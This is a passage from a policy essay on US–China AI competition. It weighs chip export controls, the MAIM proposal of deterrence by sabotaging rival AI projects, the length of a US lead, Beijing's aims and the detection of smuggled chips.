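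Fear of retaliation already affects American policy. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed action against a company suspected of diverting chips in order to avoid a "blow up" with China (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)).

### Do controls help or hurt the chances of agreement?

Chip controls could give the United States something to trade, since Beijing wants them loosened. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the spiral of new controls, which gives Xi a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. The November rule did not end talks, but nothing suggests that China offered a safety measure in return for looser controls.

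Export controls can only work as a bargaining chip if Washington is willing to relax them. Amodei's November essay calls for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and Sheehan also opposes trading them for safety promises. If nothing China does on safety can loosen the controls, they give China no reason to do more, though they may still limit how fast it can develop AI.

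Controls could also make an agreement easier to verify. They keep more of the world's chips in countries that might admit inspectors, and the November rule requires suppliers to keep records of who uses the chips. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, a tool that inspectors would want. However, the suppliers' records go to the US government, so China would have little reason to trust them.

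The strongest objection to chip controls is that they push China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell China more chips to keep it dependent on American technology. Hindustan Times cites a forecast by the bank UBS that Chinese companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

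That percentage could rise mainly because imports fall, since China's output is still small. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese company CXMT makes is usable. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls began, so it would probably seek self-sufficiency even without them, though perhaps less urgently. A Chinese government adviser told The Straits Times that he would rather see the American restrictions as a "window period" in which China could develop its own industry.

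The evidence that chip controls slow Chinese companies is so far stronger than the evidence that they prevent cooperation. The balance could change if China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers. The United States would then have less to offer, and inspectors would have a second supply chain to monitor.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterrence through threats of sabotage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world with superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the technology or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would have little reason to start it.

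Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly tamper with a training run to spoil the model. If that failed, they could use computer viruses to attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack. It combines deterrence with tight control of chips and investment in the country's own AI industry.

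The threat works only if a rival can detect a dangerous project in time. A particular concern in the paper is AI that improves itself with little human help. But Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum, and companies have used AI in their research for years, so a spy might see thousands of chips running experiments and not know whether people were still in charge. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, argues that states would have to set the threshold for action much earlier, at a point rivals could recognise while there was still time.

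The rival must also be able to stop the project. If a state spread its work over ten sites and each attack had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of disabling all ten would be only 35 per cent. Disabling most of them would delay the project, but it could resume from the surviving copies of the weights. The Stuxnet attack damaged Iran's centrifuges without ending its nuclear programme, and an AI project might recover faster because it can rent or move chips. The rival might have to repeat the sabotage many times, with a greater risk of war each time.

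A state must also believe that holding back will keep it safe. Suppose it expects a 60 per cent chance of sabotage if it tries to build superintelligence and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Restraint then cuts the risk by 50 percentage points. If its rival also attacks ordinary AI projects, raising the risk under restraint to 50 per cent, restraint cuts the risk by only 10 points and the threat deters very little. Secret sabotage makes restraint seem even less safe, because a government whose companies suffer unexplained failures may blame its rival for ordinary bugs.

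In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would require a state to strike first, against a project that had not yet harmed anyone and might never do so. A leader might hesitate to give that order, and a rival who expected this hesitation might go ahead with the project.

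Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a great power would consider sabotage anyway if it saw a rival about to gain an overwhelming advantage, so governments should make the situation more stable instead of ignoring the danger. Their argument is a good reason to keep data centres away from cities and to discuss warning signs, but it doesn't show that a government would recognise the right moment to attack, or that a nuclear-armed rival would accept a strike on its territory without hitting back.

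MAIM does not need a treaty, but it would work better if, as under a treaty, each side knew what the other was building, agreed on what was forbidden and was confident that permitted work was safe from attack.

### Would a lead last?

Rhodium Group sees the main disagreement over chip controls as a dispute about self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. If self-improvement gives the first country to achieve it a decisive lead, a temporary advantage in chips could become permanent. If its effects are gradual, rivals will have time to catch up. Anthropic leans towards the first view because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Huang expects self-improvement to be one more step in ordinary progress.

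Rhodium Group estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than China under two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on renting and smuggling and stops H200 sales.

The last two columns below convert Rhodium Group's ratios into a rough US lead, measured as the months China would need to match a model that the United States can train today. Both columns assume that each country's computing power doubles every nine months. One assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed to a tenth each year, and the other to a third.

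| Policy and year | US computing power relative to China's | Lead if algorithms improve 10-fold a year | Lead if they improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting allowed, 2027 | 7 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| Renting allowed, 2030 | 3 to 5 times | 4 to 6 months | 7 to 10 months |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 times | 9 months | 15 months |
| Strict controls, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17 times | 11 months | 17 months |
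| Strict controls, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5 times | 6 months | 10 months |

On these assumptions, strict controls add a few months to the lead, and Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is achievable only if algorithms improve slowly. The calculation assumes that both countries learn of new algorithms at the same time and use the same share of their chips for their best model. The lead could be much longer if American companies kept their discoveries secret and used AI to make more of them, but distillation would shorten it.

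### Would anyone spend it on safety?

A lead helps safety only if the leading country is willing to give up some of it. If the United States were 12 months ahead and paused for six months to fix its models, its lead would shrink to six months. A government that regarded the smaller lead as a defeat would never pause, and Trump's objections to a slowdown suggest he might see it that way.

A national lead doesn't protect a company from its domestic rivals. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when American companies were already ahead of Chinese ones. Keeping chips from China doesn't slow OpenAI or Google, so the case for using a lead to take more time on safety also depends on American regulation or an agreement between American companies.

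The pauses of 2026 show that leading companies will sometimes accept delay. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

Anthropic believes the Chinese government is determined to lead in AI, and points to tens of billions of dollars in subsidies and an army that is preparing for battles fought with AI. This shows that China wants powerful AI, but it is consistent with either a race to superintelligence or an effort to use AI widely. The government's AI+ Initiative is mainly an effort at wide use, which aims to bring AI into the economy and the state.

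Beijing's treatment of American chips is more revealing. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so the shipment would have added nearly a third to the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates China had at the end of 2025. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years would probably have let the chips in. Beijing seems to care more about building its own industry, though it may have feared that Washington would later cut off supplies. It could change its mind if self-improving AI began to look decisive.

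### Can anyone detect cheating?

Opponents of agreement often assume that China could cheat without being caught, and chip smuggling is some evidence for this. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions. That much power would run roughly 1.5 million H100s, which is near the top of Epoch AI's estimated range for the end of 2025, although newer chips do more work with the same power.

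Public trade records did contain clues about the missing chips. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, because China counts goods that arrive through other countries. Ordinary servers account for some of the difference, but Nanos and colleagues think the high prices of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia point to AI chips. The group sells data on the chip industry and relies partly on private sources, so outsiders can't check its total. Still, trade records can show that many chips have gone missing, but not where they are.

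All three strategies depend on knowing where the chips are. If the United States can't trace them, smuggling will erode its lead and hidden chips will undermine a treaty. Sabotage needs the most precise information, because a government has to know which building to attack, and a mistake could start a war.
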